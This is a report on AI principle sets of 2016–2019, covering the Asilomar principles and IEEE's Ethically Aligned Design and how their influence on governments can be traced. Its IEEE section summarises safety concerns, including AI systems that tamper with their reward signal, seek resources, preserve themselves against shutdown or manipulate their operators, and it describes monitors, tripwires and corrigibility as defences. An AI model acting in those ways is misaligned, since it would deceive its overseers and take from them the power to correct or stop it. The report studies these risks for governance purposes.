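# Non-governmental AI principles of 2016–2019 and their influence on governments

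## What the principle sets were and how influence on governments can be shown

Between 2016 and 2019, researchers, professional bodies and civil society groups published lists of principles for artificial intelligence (AI), which were short statements of what people who build or use the technology ought to do. The lists were not legally binding. Governments and intergovernmental organisations were beginning to write AI strategies and recommendations, and later wrote laws. Many of those texts share ideas with the lists, and sometimes whole phrases. Whether one concludes that the lists caused these similarities depends on what one accepts as evidence.

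A principle set is a published list of norms for developing or using AI that is not legally binding. *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (Zeng, Lu and Huangfu, 2018) collected 27 of them, selecting documents that list separate items and express their proposers' values, and excluding technical standards. A typical item is the seventh of the *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) from the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology: "If an AI system causes harm, it should be possible to ascertain why." It doesn't specify who must ascertain the cause or any penalty for failing to do so.

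Thirteen of the 27 sets came from universities, non-profits and similar bodies, ten from industry and four from governments. In a wider search, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found 84 documents, 88 per cent of which appeared after 2016. Companies wrote 19 of these, government agencies 18, and academic institutions, non-profits and professional associations 23 between them. A team at Arizona State University also counted private standards, codes of conduct and similar documents, and found 634 from 2001–2019, about nine in ten of them from the last three years of that period (Brookings, *How soft law is used in AI governance*). Non-governmental authors outside industry therefore never wrote most of the documents, but research and professional organisations were among the first to publish, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021).

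### Why the lists came before most government policy

Marchant (2019), a lawyer, explained in *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence* why governments had difficulty regulating AI. Rulemaking was too slow for the technology. AI also cut across industries and agencies' remits, and some concerns, from biased algorithms to "existential risks from future super-intelligence", fell within no agency's remit. Governments competing for the industry did not want to be the ones to slow it down. A learned society faces none of these obstacles. It can publish a list of principles within months and revise it the next year, and the list applies in any country where people choose to follow it.

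Clarke (2019) was more critical. In *Principles for AI*, a sourcebook of 22 such documents, he argued that suppliers and users of AI feared regulation and published principles to calm the public. This explanation fits a company's principles better than it fits a declaration from Amnesty International, and Clarke himself distinguished the lists written by public-interest advocates from the others.

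Some of the groups that wrote principles openly wanted governments to take them up. IEEE, the engineers' professional organisation, hoped to "facilitate the emergence of national and global policies that align with these principles" (quoted in Marchant). The Public Voice, a civil society coalition, asked for its *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018) to enter national law and international agreements. The explanatory memorandum to the guidelines called the moment timely because governments were still developing their proposals.

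Ideas could also have passed from governments to the lists. South Korea began a robot ethics charter in 2007, although Marchant could find no final version, and a draft on robotics was before the European Parliament in 2016.

### Terms

Marchant calls all of this soft law, meaning any substantive expectation that a government cannot directly enforce. A slightly narrower definition is more useful for examining what governments did. It covers norms that states or organisations endorse without taking on a legal duty to follow them. By this definition, the AI Principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, are soft law, but the European Union's AI Act is not. Both are governmental texts, a term that covers any strategy, recommendation, declaration, resolution or law from a state or an organisation of states.

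Catastrophic risk is the possibility of harm on the scale of very many deaths or the breakdown of a society. Existential risk is the possibility of human extinction, or of permanent and drastic damage to humanity's future. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's population would be catastrophic but not existential, because the survivors could rebuild.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual tasks that people can do, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all domains. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. These ideas are distinct, though people often confuse them. If a trading program's owners cannot switch it off for an hour, they have lost control of it even though it is not superintelligent. An army could also cause a catastrophe without any loss of control, using a system that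 obeyed every order.

The Future of Life Institute used "catastrophic or existential risks" in its 21st principle and "superintelligence" in its 23rd without defining either term. Most of the sets that Zeng and colleagues examined mention neither AGI nor superintelligence. Rare terms like these make influence easier to trace, because a later text that uses them has fewer possible sources.

### The main texts in order

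A text cannot have influenced one that was finished before it, so dates matter, and sources disagree on some of them. The Asilomar page is dated 11 August 2017, but the conference behind the principles took place in early January, according to CSER (2017), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. Hibbard (2017) replied to the "recently published" principles on 1 February in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*. The Council of Europe's web list, *Ethical frameworks*, puts the Toronto Declaration under 2017, but Access Now and Amnesty International launched it in May 2018. Clarke dates the guidelines of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence to May 2017, but the society had adopted the Japanese text that February.

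Several sets also went through versions, and an official could have read two of them, IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* and the Montreal Declaration, long before they were final. IEEE released a draft for public comment in 2016. A second draft followed a year later, and the first full edition came out on 25 March 2019, according to CSER's *IEEE Ethically Aligned Design published* (2019). The Montreal Declaration was formally launched on 4 December 2018, the date of Mila's *Official Launch of the Montréal Declaration for Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), but Zeng and colleagues had already collected a 2017 version.

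| Date | Text | Issuer | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | Ethically Aligned Design, version 1 | IEEE | Principle set |
| January 2017 | Asilomar AI Principles | Future of Life Institute | Principle set |
| February 2017 | Resolution on civil law rules on robotics | European Parliament | Governmental text |
| February 2017 | Ethical Guidelines | Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence | Principle set |
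| July 2017 | Draft AI R&D Guidelines | Japan's communications ministry | Governmental text |
| April 2018 | AI in the UK: ready, willing and able? | House of Lords committee | Governmental text |
| May 2018 | Toronto Declaration | Access Now and Amnesty International | Principle set |
| August 2018 | Resolution on the Asilomar AI Principles | California legislature | Governmental text |
| October 2018 | Universal Guidelines for AI | The Public Voice | Principle set |
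| December 2018 | Montreal Declaration, final version | Université de Montréal | Principle set |
| March 2019 | Ethically Aligned Design, First Edition | IEEE | Principle set |
| March 2019 | Social Principles of Human-Centric AI | Government of Japan | Governmental text |
| April 2019 | Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI | European Commission's expert group (AI HLEG) | Governmental text |
| May 2019 | OECD AI Principles | OECD | Governmental text |
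| June 2019 | G20 AI Principles | G20 | Governmental text |
| November 2021 | Recommendation on the Ethics of AI | UNESCO | Governmental text |
| June 2024 | AI Act | European Union | Governmental text |
| September 2024 | Framework Convention on AI | Council of Europe | Governmental text |

### Four kinds of evidence

Political scientists faced this problem earlier when studying lobbying. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, treats influence as a causal relation between what an actor wants and what is decided. Researchers can trace the process step by step, ask the people involved who mattered, or compare the outcome with what each group wanted. Tracing the process tends to find too little influence, because meetings leave no record and researchers mistake missing evidence for a lack of influence. Comparing outcomes with wishes tends to find too much, because a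 group may get what it wanted for reasons unrelated to the group. Since each method has its own errors, Dür recommends combining them.

There are four main kinds of evidence that a principle set influenced a government. From hardest to easiest to explain away, they are adoption by name, citation, shared distinctive wording, and shared authors.

Adoption by name occurs when a public body formally endorses a set of principles by name, as California's legislature did with the Asilomar Principles. This cannot happen by coincidence, so it proves that the body knew of the principles and approved of them. It does not prove that anyone acted differently as a result, because a legislature can endorse a list without spending money or creating a duty.

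Citation is weaker evidence of influence, because it shows only that the drafters of a governmental text, or at least whoever compiled its footnotes, knew of a set. The Council of Europe's list has twelve entries, including Google's and Microsoft's principles, the Asilomar Principles and the Universal Guidelines, and carries a notice that the views in them are not the Council's own. An official who read the whole list might have drawn heavily on one entry or used none of them. A citation attached to a particular sentence is much stronger evidence than an entry in a bibliography.

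Shared wording is evidence of influence only if it is distinctive. Jobin and colleagues found transparency in 73 of their 84 documents, so its presence in a government strategy doesn't identify a particular source. Longer or more unusual phrases can. Researchers have used matching text to trace model bills, the ready-made drafts that political groups circulate, into the laws of American states; *Quantitative Intertextuality from the Digital Humanities Perspective* (2025) surveys this work. Single words can mislead even when they match exactly, because their meanings may differ. Zeng and colleagues point out that "self-improvement" in the Asilomar text is something an AI system might do to itself and a reason for caution, while in the Japanese society's guidelines it is a duty of the members.

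Software that compares meaning instead of exact words also has problems. *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament* (Suresh, Radojevic and colleagues, 2023) matched lobby groups' position papers with members' speeches. No list of true links existed, so the study tested its matches against retweets and disclosed meetings. Its best method scored 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Similarity was therefore informative, but many individual matches would have been wrong, and measuring the method's accuracy required evidence of contact between people.

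Shared authors are the weakest evidence of influence on their own. Someone who signs a principle set and later joins an expert group, a body that a government appoints to draft or advise on a text, has an opportunity to bring ideas from the set into that text. But the other members may outvote them, or they may have long held the same opinions and put them into both documents, in which case the set itself had no influence. Shared authorship is most useful as support for a match in wording, because it shows how the wording could have reached the government text.

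This order ranks links by how certain they are, not by the size of their effect. A resolution may adopt 23 principles by name without changing anything, and a committee member may change a clause that later becomes law without citing a source. Dür notes that influence is especially easy to miss when officials are deciding what a text will cover, because any dispute may be over by the time a draft is public.

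Influence can also pass through several texts. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the AI Act uses the OECD's definition of an AI system. Pasqua, in *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance*, traces the Act's transparency and accountability requirements to the AI HLEG's 2019 guidelines. Both links are between governmental texts. To connect a non-governmental principle set to the Act, one would also have to show that the set shaped the OECD's text or the guidelines, and that the part it shaped was carried into the Act.

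### Common sources

Two texts may also agree because both drew on a third. Most of what the principle sets contain was not new in 2016. Data protection law already gave Europeans rights over information about themselves, so it is an obvious source for the Asilomar principle that people should be able to access and control their data, and for any similar line in a European strategy. Human rights law had long covered dignity and discrimination. Beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice came from bioethics. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out these four principles for medicine in 1979, and the European Parliament's robotics text lists them all.

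The bioethical framing can also come from the scholar who compares the documents. Jobin and colleagues report non-maleficence in 60 of their 84 documents, but they included "safety", "security" and "precaution" in that category, so the figure does not show that 60 groups of drafters had medical ethics in mind.

The influence of the Universal Guidelines is hard to show. The Public Voice released them at the international conference of data protection commissioners, with the endorsement of Giovanni Buttarelli, then the European Data Protection Supervisor, as CAIDP's *Universal Guidelines for AI* (2018) records. The commissioners issued their own declaration on AI that same month. Agreement between the two documents may reflect borrowing, but both groups had worked with the same privacy law for years and would have agreed on much anyway. Shared rare vocabulary can also have another source. An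 official who uses the word "superintelligence" may have got it from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, or from a newspaper review, without ever seeing the Asilomar list.

An invented case shows how to test for influence. In March 2018 an engineering society publishes three principles: people may ask for the reasons behind an automated decision about them; AI should do no harm; and operators must keep a record of every near miss for eleven years. In June 2019 the government of the same country publishes an AI strategy that contains all three and cites no sources.

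The dates are consistent with influence. However, the right to reasons resembles a rule in the country's data protection law, and "do no harm" is a medical commonplace, so the government could have written both clauses without the engineers. That leaves the eleven-year requirement in the clause on near misses. If an old aviation rule also requires eleven years, the match is weak evidence, since both sets of drafters could have copied that rule. But suppose that a search finds no such rule, that the government's first draft, from January 2019, had no clause on near misses, that the engineers sent in a comment in February, and that one of them sat on the drafting committee. Influence would then be by far the most likely explanation for that clause, even without a citation. The evidence for influence on the other two clauses would be no stronger than before.

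## The Asilomar AI Principles: a conference survey and its 23 results

The Asilomar AI Principles came out of a conference that the Future of Life Institute held at Asilomar, California, from 5 to 8 January 2017. More than 100 people took part, according to the Wikipedia article *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI*. They came by invitation and included AI researchers from universities and companies, economists, lawyers and philosophers. The organisers wrote the main accounts of the drafting, the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) and the epilogue to *Life 3.0* (2017) by Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and co-founder of the institute.

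*The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) is an unrelated document with a similar name. It presents principles from a different meeting at the same site.

### From existing reports to a final survey

Lucas Perry, a member of the institute's team, began by reading the reports on AI that the team had found and extracting the opinions in them. According to Tegmark, the reports included a Stanford University study, two White House reports and the first version of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*. The team then grouped similar opinions, cut repetition and bureaucratic language, and added some influential views that people had expressed only in talks or informally, producing a single list of short principles.

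In Conn's *Patrick Lin Interview* (2017), Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University who signed the principles, called them "something like a meta-analysis" of earlier proposals. A later American strategy that shares an idea with the list may therefore have taken it directly from the White House reports. IEEE's draft, which appeared on 13 December 2016, had less time to affect the first version of the list, which the Future of Life Institute sent to attendees in the month before the conference.

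The attendees answered a survey about this list, suggesting changes and new principles, and the institute revised it heavily. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the principles that interested them most. They rewrote some, added others, and in several cases produced competing versions of the same principle. The organisers then surveyed all the attendees on each version and kept only versions with at least 90% support. Some had more than 97%.

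With a threshold this high, any minority larger than a tenth can veto a principle. In a room of 100, eleven people could remove a principle that the other 89 thought was the most important, while one that everyone found mildly agreeable would pass. The rule favours general wording, because every added detail, such as a deadline or a named authority, gives someone a reason to vote no. When there were competing versions of a principle, people who wanted a demanding one could end up with a vaguer one that their opponents also accepted.

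Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed the principles but was "a little bit torn", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Dan Weld Interview*. He had concerns about the wording of many of them, and the list did not reflect which ones he thought mattered most. He also said that many would have been just as true of biotechnology or pesticides. He signed because he agreed with their spirit and thought it important to move forward.

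Tegmark recorded one of the rejected principles in an endnote. It warned against strong assumptions about whether advanced AI would "possess or require consciousness or feelings". The last of many versions replaced "consciousness" with "subjective experience", but only 88% of attendees approved it, two points short of the 90% required. Other principles Tegmark favoured were also rejected, but he does not give their wording. Neither his account nor the Future of Life Institute's includes the score of each principle that passed, so readers cannot tell whether the one on existential risk barely reached 90% or was almost unanimous. Recordings supply only some of the missing information, because the institute posted talks only with the speaker's approval.

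### The three parts of the list

The first five principles, headed "Research Issues", cover the funding and conduct of AI research. The research should aim to create beneficial intelligence, and investment in AI should come with money for research on safety, law and ethics. Researchers should exchange ideas with policymakers and trust one another, and teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety.

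Principles 6 to 18, "Ethics and Values", cover subjects that many other groups also addressed, including safety, privacy, human control and the sharing of benefits. Hibbard thought the two principles on transparency were much too narrow because they cover only the reasons for harm and for judicial decisions. He wanted developers to disclose the purpose and means of advanced systems in general. Principle 18 opposes an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons. Weld objected that it does not specify what either side should do, and that each side can blame the other because a race takes two.

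The last five principles are the "Longer-term Issues". Almost every principle uses the word "should". Only three use "must": Principle 13 on personal data and liberty, Principle 21 on catastrophic risks, and Principle 22 on self-improving systems. No principle names a body to check compliance.

### Principles 19 to 23

Principle 19, "Capability Caution", is about what people should believe and requires no action. Since there is no consensus, "we" (which could mean AI researchers or everyone) should avoid "strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". The principle rules out only confident declarations that AI will never get past some point, so someone who announces that superintelligence is certain to arrive within five years has not violated it. The rejected principle on consciousness had nearly the same form, but it warned against overconfidence on either side.

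Signatories accepted Principle 19 for very different reasons, some of which Ariel Conn, the institute's media director, collected in *How Smart Can AI Get?* (Conn, 2017). Stefano Ermon of Stanford thought caution was wise because people a century ago could hardly have imagined the present. Guruduth Banavar of IBM, by contrast, did not want "artificial limits on how advanced AI can be", which is a reason to build more capable systems.

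Weld agreed with the sentence but thought it implied that superhuman general AI was an immediate danger. He thought this distracted people from larger and nearer problems, such as job losses and terrorists misusing AI. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville defended the principle by comparing AI safety to cryptography, where the default is to plan for the worst case. He argued that safety researchers should likewise assume that AI will become "maximally capable", because they will still be well prepared if they turn out to be wrong.

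Yampolskiy's argument is strongest if preparing for too much takes little attention away from other problems. Weld objects that focusing on superintelligence does take attention away from unemployment. The two men could therefore agree that nobody knows AI's upper limits and still disagree about what researchers should work on. How much this disagreement matters depends on how far the two kinds of work overlap. Weld himself gave an example of overlap in AI systems that can explain their decisions, which people will need long before AGI and also for AGI.

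Under Principle 20, "Importance", people should prepare for advanced AI with care and resources that match its possible effects, because it could bring "a profound change in the history of life on Earth". The text does not specify who should do this, although in practice only governments and large organisations have resources on that scale. Nor does it specify whether the change would be good or bad, so both enthusiasts and pessimists can agree with it. Kay Firth-Butterfield, a law professor at the University of Texas, expected profound change even before AI became "advanced". She also warned that society's institutions do not encourage long-term planning.

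Only Principle 21, "Risks", names "catastrophic or existential risks". Planning and mitigation must be "commensurate with their expected impact", though again the text does not specify who is responsible. Expected impact usually means the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, so a 1% chance of 1,000 deaths counts the same as ten certain deaths. Lin objected that "commensurate" could refer to the probability, the damage or the expected value, and that these could lead to different conclusions. He imagined a risk to everyone in the world with a probability of 0.000001%, or one in 100 million.

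That probability gives 80 expected deaths among eight billion people, which would justify only a modest effort. But if one also counts future people who would never be born, and there could have been ten quadrillion of them, the same probability gives an expected loss of 100 million lives, and the risk outranks almost everything else. Principle 21 does not specify which calculation to use.

Conn's *Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent AI?* (2017) reports two other objections from Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety non-profit. He thought that attention should go where it is most useful, so a smaller risk that people can reduce may deserve more of it than a larger one they can do little about. He also found the principle vague and proposed a stronger version, in which developing machines that can learn and plan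 as well as humans across many domains "poses enormous global accident risks" if people mishandle it.

Weld's comments suggest why a sentence like that would have had difficulty reaching 90%. He was happy to endorse Principle 21, since nobody could want to ignore a technology's risks, but he did not think people should spend much time worrying about existential risk from AI. The adopted wording leaves the size of the risk open, so someone who thinks it is negligible can accept the principle and do almost nothing.

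Tegmark conceded that some of the principles at first sound about as controversial as praise for motherhood, but he argued that negating them shows that many have "real teeth". Declaring superintelligence impossible violates Principle 19, and calling research on reducing existential risk from AI a total waste violates Principle 21. The list does therefore exclude some opinions, but a company could reject both of these opinions without changing anything it does. Tegmark's comparison with the institute's previous conference, in Puerto Rico in 2015, is better evidence that the principles mattered. The most alarming word in that meeting's open letter was "pitfalls", and he thought the attendees would never have adopted the Asilomar Principles then.

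Principle 22 covers recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself and the improved version makes further improvements, as well as systems that copy themselves. If either process could lead to "rapidly increasing quality or quantity", the systems must be under "strict safety and control measures". In practice this duty would fall mainly on the people who build and run them. Of the five, this principle is the closest to a regulation, because it identifies a type of system and imposes a requirement on it. But it permits people to build such systems, and it does not define "strict". It also applies only to systems "designed" to improve or copy themselves, so read literally it excludes a system that starts doing so against its makers' intentions.

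Principle 23, "Common Good", permits anyone to develop superintelligence only to serve widely shared ethical ideals and to benefit all humanity "rather than one state or organization". Lin thought it might be the most ambitious principle on the list, and asked whose ethics people should follow if they have no common set of values. The principle also does not specify who would judge a developer's purposes, so a company that sincerely believed its superintelligence would help everyone could consider itself compliant.

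The idea and much of the wording very probably come from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Under its "common good principle", anyone who develops superintelligence should do so only to benefit all humanity and to serve "widely shared ethical ideals". The Asilomar version reverses the order of the two conditions and adds the phrase about one state or organisation. The list does not credit Bostrom, but the name and the distinctive wording match, the book came out more than two years earlier, and he attended the conference. If a government text used the same formula, only the added phrase would point to Asilomar rather than the book.

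### Signatures and later demands

More than 1,500 people had signed the principles by 31 January 2017, according to CSER. The Future of Life Institute's page still shows an older count of 1,200 AI and robotics researchers and 2,342 others, but by spring 2026 the total was 5,720, including 1,797 researchers. People who signed online could only accept the finished text, so the 90% figure describes only opinion at the conference. California's legislature endorsed the principles in 2018.

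The institute's later demands were much more specific. On 22 March 2023 it published an open letter that called on all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter quoted Principle 20 and complained that nobody was planning for AI with the care that principle calls for. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI Open Letters*, 31,810 people signed. Since the letter specified who should stop, what they should stop doing and for how long, anyone could check whether the labs complied, and Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) reported that they did not. Showing that someone had failed to comply with Principle 20 would be much harder. In a joint letter in October 2023, the institute and Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group, called on the US government to adopt three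 specific policies.

The Statement on Superintelligence, launched on 22 October 2025, went further (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). Its signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably. In a press release, Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who signed it, called it a proposal to require adequate safety measures rather than a ban "in the usual sense" (Hardin, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, 2026).

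Even on Russell's reading, the statement reverses the default in Principle 23, which allows a developer with the right purpose to go ahead. Under the statement, nobody may go ahead until scientists and the public are satisfied, however good the purpose. The public's role is also new. In 2017 the institute looked for agreement among the people at its conference. In 2025 it made public support a condition and published a national US poll alongside the statement. In that poll, 64% thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

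More than 50,000 people had signed by the time of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, about nine times as many as signed the Asilomar Principles. A signature count includes only a text's supporters, while the survey at Asilomar also counted those who disagreed.

The institute still uses lists of principles. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reported that in March 2026 a coalition of conservatives, progressives, labour unions and faith groups announced a declaration of 34 principles under five themes, which Tegmark had helped to coordinate. The institute now also criticises individual companies. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), a statement of 18 November, is about the technology that Principle 22 covers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario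 Amodei, attended the Asilomar conference in 2017.

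## IEEE's Ethically Aligned Design: three versions and a missing chapter on superintelligence

One of the reports behind the Asilomar list was the first version of *Ethically Aligned Design*, which IEEE had released a few weeks before the conference. IEEE describes itself as the world's largest technical professional organisation, with more than 420,000 members in over 160 countries. It runs conferences, publishes journals and, through its Standards Association, writes technical standards. These are detailed specifications that let products from different makers work together or set a level of safety for them to meet. The best known is probably the one behind Wi-Fi.

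Unlike the Future of Life Institute, IEEE could turn its published principles into standards, which engineers can build to and regulators or public buyers can cite by number. The ideas in *Ethically Aligned Design* could therefore reach governments through both the document itself and the standards that grew out of it.

### How the committees worked

The Global Initiative on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems, a programme of the IEEE Standards Association, produced Ethically Aligned Design. The roboticist Raja Chatila chaired the initiative, and John Havens was its executive director. Volunteers joined committees on topics such as law, personal data and autonomous weapons. In a 2020 interview with the podcaster Kent Bye, Havens said each chapter usually had about 12 to 15 experts. Some volunteers also served on the expert groups of the European Union and the OECD.

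For each "issue" in a chapter, a committee explained the background and offered a "candidate recommendation". One issue in version 1 was the use of "black-box" components, meaning software that developers build into their products without fully understanding how it works. The committee pointed out that the people who design and operate such a product are still responsible for the harm it does. It recommended that engineers assess the ethical risks and find indirect ways of checking the results when they cannot inspect the software itself.

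The recommendations in version 1 were only "candidate" recommendations. IEEE warned that committee members might not have agreed on the content, and that the document was not a standard, a code of conduct or a statement of policy. A committee of a dozen specialists could be much more specific than the Asilomar list because it did not need nine-tenths of a conference to agree. But nobody could call a candidate recommendation the view of the whole Initiative, let alone of IEEE's members.

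Anyone could comment on version 1 until 6 March 2017, twelve weeks after its release, and the Initiative received more than 200 pages of comments. Version 2 drew more than 300 pages. According to IEEE's *EADv2 Feedback*, the Initiative posted the second set in full, changing only the font and spacing to make them consistent. Outsiders can therefore read the objections to *Ethically Aligned Design*, unlike those in the Asilomar survey. It is much harder to find out what the committees did with them. In IEEE's *Executive Summary* of version 2, the Initiative admitted that it had intended to accept or review every comment on version 1 but had been "(happily) overwhelmed".

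Many readers found version 1 too "Western", and this criticism did have a visible effect. The Initiative conceded that its first 100 or so members came largely from North America and the European Union. It recruited people from China, Japan, Brazil, Iran and several other countries, and set up a committee on classical ethics to look at other traditions.

### From version 1 to the First Edition

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | First Edition |
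|---|---|---|---|
| Published | December 2016 | December 2017 | March 2019 |
| Contributors, by IEEE's count | over 100 | over 250 | over 1,000 |
| Chapters | 8 | 13 | 11 |
| General principles | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Status of the proposals | Candidate recommendations | Candidate recommendations | Recommendations |
| Chapter on AGI and superintelligence | Yes | Yes | No |
| Related standards projects | 3 | 11 | 14 |

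The document grew from 136 pages in version 1 to the 294 that Tech Monitor reported for the First Edition. The number of contributors is less certain. The Standards Association's board credited more than a thousand experts, while Havens said over 700 people worked on the three editions and about 900 saw the final text before release.

Version 2 kept the eight topics of version 1 and added five: policy, well-being, classical ethics, mixed reality and affective computing (the study of systems that detect or imitate emotions). The First Edition dropped three of the thirteen and added an opening chapter on how the principles fit together.

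The four general principles of version 1 concerned human rights, responsibility, transparency, and education about misuse. Version 2 added a fifth, well-being. The First Edition added three more: people's control over their data, evidence that a system is effective, and the competence of its operators. It also adopted "shall", the word standards use for requirements, in seven of its eight principles. Some of these principles would be impossible to satisfy literally. For example, creators "shall guard against all potential misuses and risks", but no engineer can foresee every misuse.

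A line in version 1 may be the source of one of the Asilomar principles. The IEEE committee wrote that if an AI system causes harm, "it must always be possible to discover the root cause". The seventh Asilomar principle, on ascertaining why a system caused harm, has the same structure but uses "should" instead of "must always". Borrowing is plausible because the Asilomar organisers had used IEEE's draft. But air accident investigators had long worked from the same idea, so both groups could have taken it from them.

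Havens told Bye that the Future of Life Institute had used version 2 for its principles. That cannot be right, because version 2 appeared eleven months after the Asilomar conference. He may have been thinking of version 1. By the end of 2017, the Asilomar Principles had also influenced the Initiative, which listed them first among the reports that had contributed to version 2.

### The chapter on AGI and superintelligence

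Chapter 4 of version 1 was titled "Safety and Beneficence of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) and Artificial Superintelligence (ASI)". Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Richard Mallah, who directed AI projects at the Future of Life Institute, led the committee that wrote it. The chapter was only seven pages long, but its recommendations were far more detailed than the five "Longer-term Issues" in the Asilomar list.

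The committee began with the problem of mis-specified objectives. Engineers train many AI systems to score well on an objective function, a formula that measures success, but the formula can fail to capture what the engineers wanted. A system might then find a way to control its reward signal, or behave badly in conditions unlike those it trained in. Sufficiently capable systems might also seek resources and try to preserve themselves, because both are useful for almost any goal. The committee expected these problems to worsen as systems became more capable, so it wanted developers to put increasing effort into safety.

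It asked AI research teams to contribute to research on known safety problems, make their systems' reasoning understandable, build secure environments for testing, ensure that systems fail gracefully in unfamiliar conditions, and keep them "corrigible". The last requirement directly addresses loss of control. A corrigible system lets its operators shut it down and modify it, and if this is difficult, it helps them or at least does not resist.

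The committee's second issue was that safety may be difficult to add later, which it illustrated with the programming language C. C marks the end of text with a zero character instead of recording the text's length at the start. This saved memory and made for elegant code. However, a program that copies text until it reaches the zero can run past the space reserved for the copy and overwrite whatever is next to it in memory. Attackers exploit this error, called a buffer overflow, and decades later it was still among the most common and damaging software vulnerabilities. The designers might have avoided it if they had thought about security as well as memory.

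The lesson for AI was to choose development methods early with safety in mind, since a team may find it very hard to change methods once a system is highly capable. The comparison is imperfect because C's designers knew what their language was for and could have compared two known formats, whereas nobody in 2016 knew how engineers would build AGI or which early choices would matter. The committee's advice on transparency is easier to defend, because tools for understanding a system are useful whichever method succeeds.

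The committee also wanted systems to be "safe by design", meaning that the other precautions should be unnecessary if everything goes to plan. If a system has strong incentives to manipulate its operators, the committee did not count it as safe by design even if engineers have blocked every action it could use to do so, because its safety depends on the restrictions having no gaps. The committee still wanted teams to use restrictions, monitors and tripwires, but as a backup.

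The committee recommended that organisations set up review boards of impartial experts with varied knowledge, and involve them from the start of any project to create very capable and autonomous systems. It also recommended that the board and the researchers agree in advance on events that would trigger a special review, such as the system dramatically exceeding expectations, rapidly improving itself, or failing to be corrigible.

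A laboratory might, for instance, predict that its new system will solve a fifth of a set of hard problems, and agree that solving more than half will count as dramatically better. If the system then solves 70%, the board has to meet, and nobody can argue that the result was unremarkable. Setting the threshold in advance is the most useful part of the proposal, because researchers who are excited by a result are badly placed to decide whether it is alarming. The committee warned that researchers may be biased towards an optimistic view of their work. The recommendation requires a review but does not specify whether the board could halt the project.

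The last group of recommendations concerned openness. The committee wanted researchers to discuss safety problems and share good practice across companies and national borders, even as AI research became more commercial. It thought the case for openness was "not quite so clear-cut" for research that makes systems more capable, and wanted researchers to weigh the risks of disclosure. This distinction is hard to apply to work that improves both safety and capability, such as a tool that shows developers why a system makes mistakes.

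The committee also recommended that institutions encourage researchers who think their laboratory is falling behind the best safety practice to tell the wider AI research community "without fear of retribution". This goes further than an internal complaints procedure because researchers would raise their concerns outside the company. But it relies on employers' goodwill, and the committee did not explain how it would fit with staff confidentiality agreements.

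The chapter ends by recommending that developers adopt Bostrom's common good principle, which also underlies the last Asilomar principle. Unlike the Asilomar list, the chapter usually identifies who should act, whether research teams, institutions or individual researchers. It describes possible effects on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, and failures that become more dangerous as systems become more capable, but it does not use the terms "catastrophic" or "existential risk". An official could have taken its advice on review boards without encountering the idea of human extinction.

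Version 2 kept the chapter, but its executive summary was more guarded. It referred to "alleged" AGI and attributed to "some theories" the view that unintended behaviour would become increasingly dangerous and difficult to correct. This may reflect the drafters' doubts about the subject, or just as easily their general dislike of loose terms, since the same summary referred to the "alleged potential for autonomous capacity" of machines and explained why the Initiative had stopped using the phrase "artificial intelligence". The summary was stronger than version 1 in one respect, because it said that developers probably could not align every type of AGI with human interests.

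### What the First Edition left out

The First Edition of March 2019 omits the chapter on AGI and superintelligence, along with those on autonomous weapons and extended reality (the new name for mixed reality). The weapons chapter had also dealt with large-scale harm. Its committee warned in 2016 that automated weapons would by default encourage conflicts to escalate rapidly.

IEEE wrote in the acknowledgements that it had not been able to include the three chapters "for timing reasons". They could appear in *Ethically Aligned Design* or another IEEE publication once reviewed and accepted. IEEE still listed the committees and thanked their chairs, including Bourgon and Mallah.

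The extended reality chapter came out on 19 May 2020, and Havens explained to Bye that "there were still some updates being made to it". The Standards Association convened a new expert group on weapons in 2020, which published *Ethical and technical challenges in the development, use, and governance of autonomous weapons systems* the next year. Koditschek's *Penn GRASP Lab Initiative on Social Implications of Autonomous Military Systems* cites a Standards Association report on the subject as a basis for work with robotics researchers at the University of Pennsylvania. IEEE does not appear to have published the AGI chapter in any form after version 2.

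The delay to the extended reality chapter supports IEEE's explanation, as does the amount of work involved. The Initiative had planned for its committees to vote on which candidate recommendations would become full recommendations, and IEEE reviewed the chapters before it dropped the word "candidate", so a chapter could easily have missed the deadline. But a missed deadline in 2019 does not explain why the AGI chapter was still missing years later, when the extended reality chapter had needed only 14 months.

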